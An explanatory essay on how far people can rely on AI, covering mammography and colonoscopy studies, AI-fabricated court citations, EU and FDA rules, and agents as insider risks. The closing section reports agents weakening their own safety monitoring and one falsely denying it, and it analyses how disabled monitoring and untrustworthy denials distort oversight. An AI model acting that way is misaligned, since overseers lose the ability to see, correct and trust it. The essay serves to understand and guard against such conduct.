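The AI in the MASAI trial is probably the best example of a system that people can rely on as they rely on an instrument. It has one task, and the researchers tested it on the kind of patients it was meant for. They also tested it with radiologists using it, so the results already include any harm from automation bias. However, the trial covered only one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. England is starting its own trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according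 to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Endoscopists without their AI

MASAI measured how well radiologists do with AI, but not how using it affects their unaided skill. Lange worried that experts who defer to AI will lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the endoscopist's screen.

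Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop is 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate.

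The drop may have had another cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking.

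The colonoscopies done *with* AI are a further reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these 734 patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points, so we might have expected around 36% with similar patients. A change in the patients would explain both low figures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the endoscopists had become less attentive. If they are right, trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because working with AI has made the endoscopists worse without it.

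A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
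|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is consistent with a moderate loss of skill, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the odds fell by 31% (though the two studies counted different growths).

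Both results could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend that hospitals separately measure doctors' performance with and without AI and schedule regular practice without it. In effect, a hospital would check its doctors as a laboratory checks its instruments. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

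### Invented citations in court

For most uses of general chatbots, nobody records every outcome, so much of the evidence consists of failures that somebody noticed. Courts have some of the best records of these failures, because judges explain their decisions in writing. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated.

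That count comes from a database created by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill.

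It isn't always clear whether AI was involved in producing a false citation. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked the citations well enough and couldn't explain where they came from, but said she hadn't used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court didn't resolve the dispute over their origin. It removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

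Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker of AI incidents nevertheless listed the case as one involving generative AI. Charlotin's database also includes some cases in which AI use was inferred, such as a Maryland case from January 2026 for which it lists the AI tool as "implied". *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected and confirmed cases together.

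The Nebraska court didn't need to know where the citations came from, because lawyers have to verify what they file whether or not they use AI. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it. The duty to verify works well for citations because looking up a case is much easier than writing a brief. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

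The rule is less effective against other errors. Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, and looking up sources won't reveal them. Most cases in Charlotin's database also involve people representing themselves, who have no license to lose and may have turned to AI because they couldn't get a lawyer.

### What incident counts leave out

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures. If people had used AI in one million court filings, 2,184 cases would mean that about one in 460 led to such a decision; with ten million, about one in 4,600. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI. According to the database's description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it tracks neither all fake citations nor all use of AI in filings.

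The count's growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. The count roughly tripled in about the first nine months of 2026, which could mean that chatbots had become less reliable. But it would also triple if people used AI in six times as many filings and the error rate halved. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fake citations.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* attempts a broader count, using three AI models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. An entry counted as overreliance only if all three models classified it as a case where people had relied on an AI system without adequately checking it. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, but their share of all reported incidents stayed fairly steady. The increase may therefore reflect wider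 use of AI and more reporting, and it doesn't show that people have become less careful.

These records also omit most of what matters for calibrated reliance. If a lawyer doesn't check a chatbot's citations and they happen to be right, nobody reports an incident. There is usually no report either when a doctor ignores a correct warning from an AI system, although the patient may suffer as much as if the doctor had followed a wrong one. Incident databases therefore can't show whether people rely on AI too much or too little overall. They are more useful for identifying what can go wrong, which helps people decide what to test.

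Tests give error rates because the testers choose the questions and check every answer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialized legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Those tools are now out of date, and lawyers may catch many such errors before filing. To measure how many get through, a court could draw 1,000 filings at random and check every citation. If it found no fake citations, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of filings contain one.

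### Accuracy and oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk AI systems between the companies that make them and the people who use them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 15 requires makers to state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in instructions for use similar to the leaflet that comes with a thermometer.

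An accuracy figure, such as a chatbot's overall accuracy on medical questions, can be true but misleading if the maker didn't measure it on cases like the user's. The maker of a mammography system can more easily provide a relevant figure, since it can report results for a particular screening program.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since training didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, and generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a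 better safeguard than awareness, at least if the two don't influence each other.

None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

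The right to disregard an AI system also doesn't specify when someone should disregard it. Pozzi and colleagues object to the view, held by some philosophers, that doctors should generally defer to a system at least as good as they are. They argue that doctors have to answer to their patients, which includes being able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment. A doctor who defers to an opaque system may make the more accurate choice and still be unable to explain it. The doctor could explain why the system deserves deference, for example by citing a trial like MASAI, but that isn't a reason specific to the patient.

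### Models that change after approval

A trial result or a declared accuracy applies to the version that researchers tested. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review of a medical device when a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This suits hardware that rarely changes, but developers may want to retrain an AI system several times a year.

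Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes to medical devices in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In its 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA says the plan should describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks the changes could have. For example, a company might plan to retrain its mammography system on images from a new scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without another review. The plan doesn't authorize the release of a version that fails or includes other changes. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't require a new one.

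This approach depends on choosing the right test. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the system used in the MASAI trial. The system scores mammograms from 1 to 10, and in the trial only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. In Norwegian data, the trial version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave a 10 to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. A test that counted all cancers together would show an improvement, even though the update may add little where radiologists most need help.

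The FDA's and the EU's rules both depend largely on what a company says its product is for. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant, and tells users that it doesn't diagnose illness, will usually avoid the requirements for medical AI. So the woman with the fever may get no stated accuracy for kidney questions and no trained overseer, even though she is using the chatbot much as she would use a medical device.

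### Agents as untrustworthy insiders

All these rules work best when an AI system gives advice and a person decides what to do. Agents also change files and settings, so their mistakes can take effect before anyone notices, and they may interfere with the systems that check them. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behavior could be benign persistence with a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

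An agent that can disable its own monitoring is a problem for anyone who treats it as an instrument, because a thermometer can't alter the records of its own accuracy. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of its runs, and monitoring catches 90% of these. If a run raises no alarm, there is about a 0.1% chance that it was harmful. If the agent also disables the monitoring in half of its harmful runs, that chance rises to about 0.55%, and the agent's record looks better even though it does harm just as often.

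Taking the agent's word doesn't help either. If an agent would deny weakening its monitoring whether or not it had done so, its denial is not evidence (the likelihood ratio is 1). An employee's denial is stronger evidence, partly because the employee could lose their job for lying.

The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports a third approach, proposed by Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella argues that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies already take similar precautions with staff they don't suspect of wrongdoing, as when a bank requires a second signature on large transfers or keeps a log that its clerks can't edit.

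This approach fits OpenAI's agents better than the other two do. If the monitoring had run on a system that the agents had no permission to change, they couldn't have weakened it by misreading an instruction. It wouldn't have mattered whether the false denial was a lie or an error, or whether the agent had beliefs at all. The precautions also don't depend on a good test record, which is useful because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

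But the comparison with employees has limits. Employees behave partly because they fear dismissal or prosecution, and it is unclear whether anything similar deters a model. A bank can solve its problem by dismissing a dishonest clerk, but every copy of a model may have the same fault. A second copy's approval is therefore a much weaker check than a second person's signature.

Human approval is probably unreliable when an agent makes many requests and few are harmful. Suppose an agent asks a supervisor for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The supervisor will see a harmful request about once a week, and will probably stop reading carefully long before the first one arrives. Companies would do better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money, and to prevent other harm by limiting what the agent can access.

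People also can't decide what to believe from distrust alone. Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from a wrong answer, but doesn't show which answers are wrong. If the woman with the fever only asks a chatbot about her kidneys, there is little to restrict, but she still needs to know how often it is right about such questions. If the chatbot can also order antibiotics for her, the pharmacy should wait for a doctor's signature.
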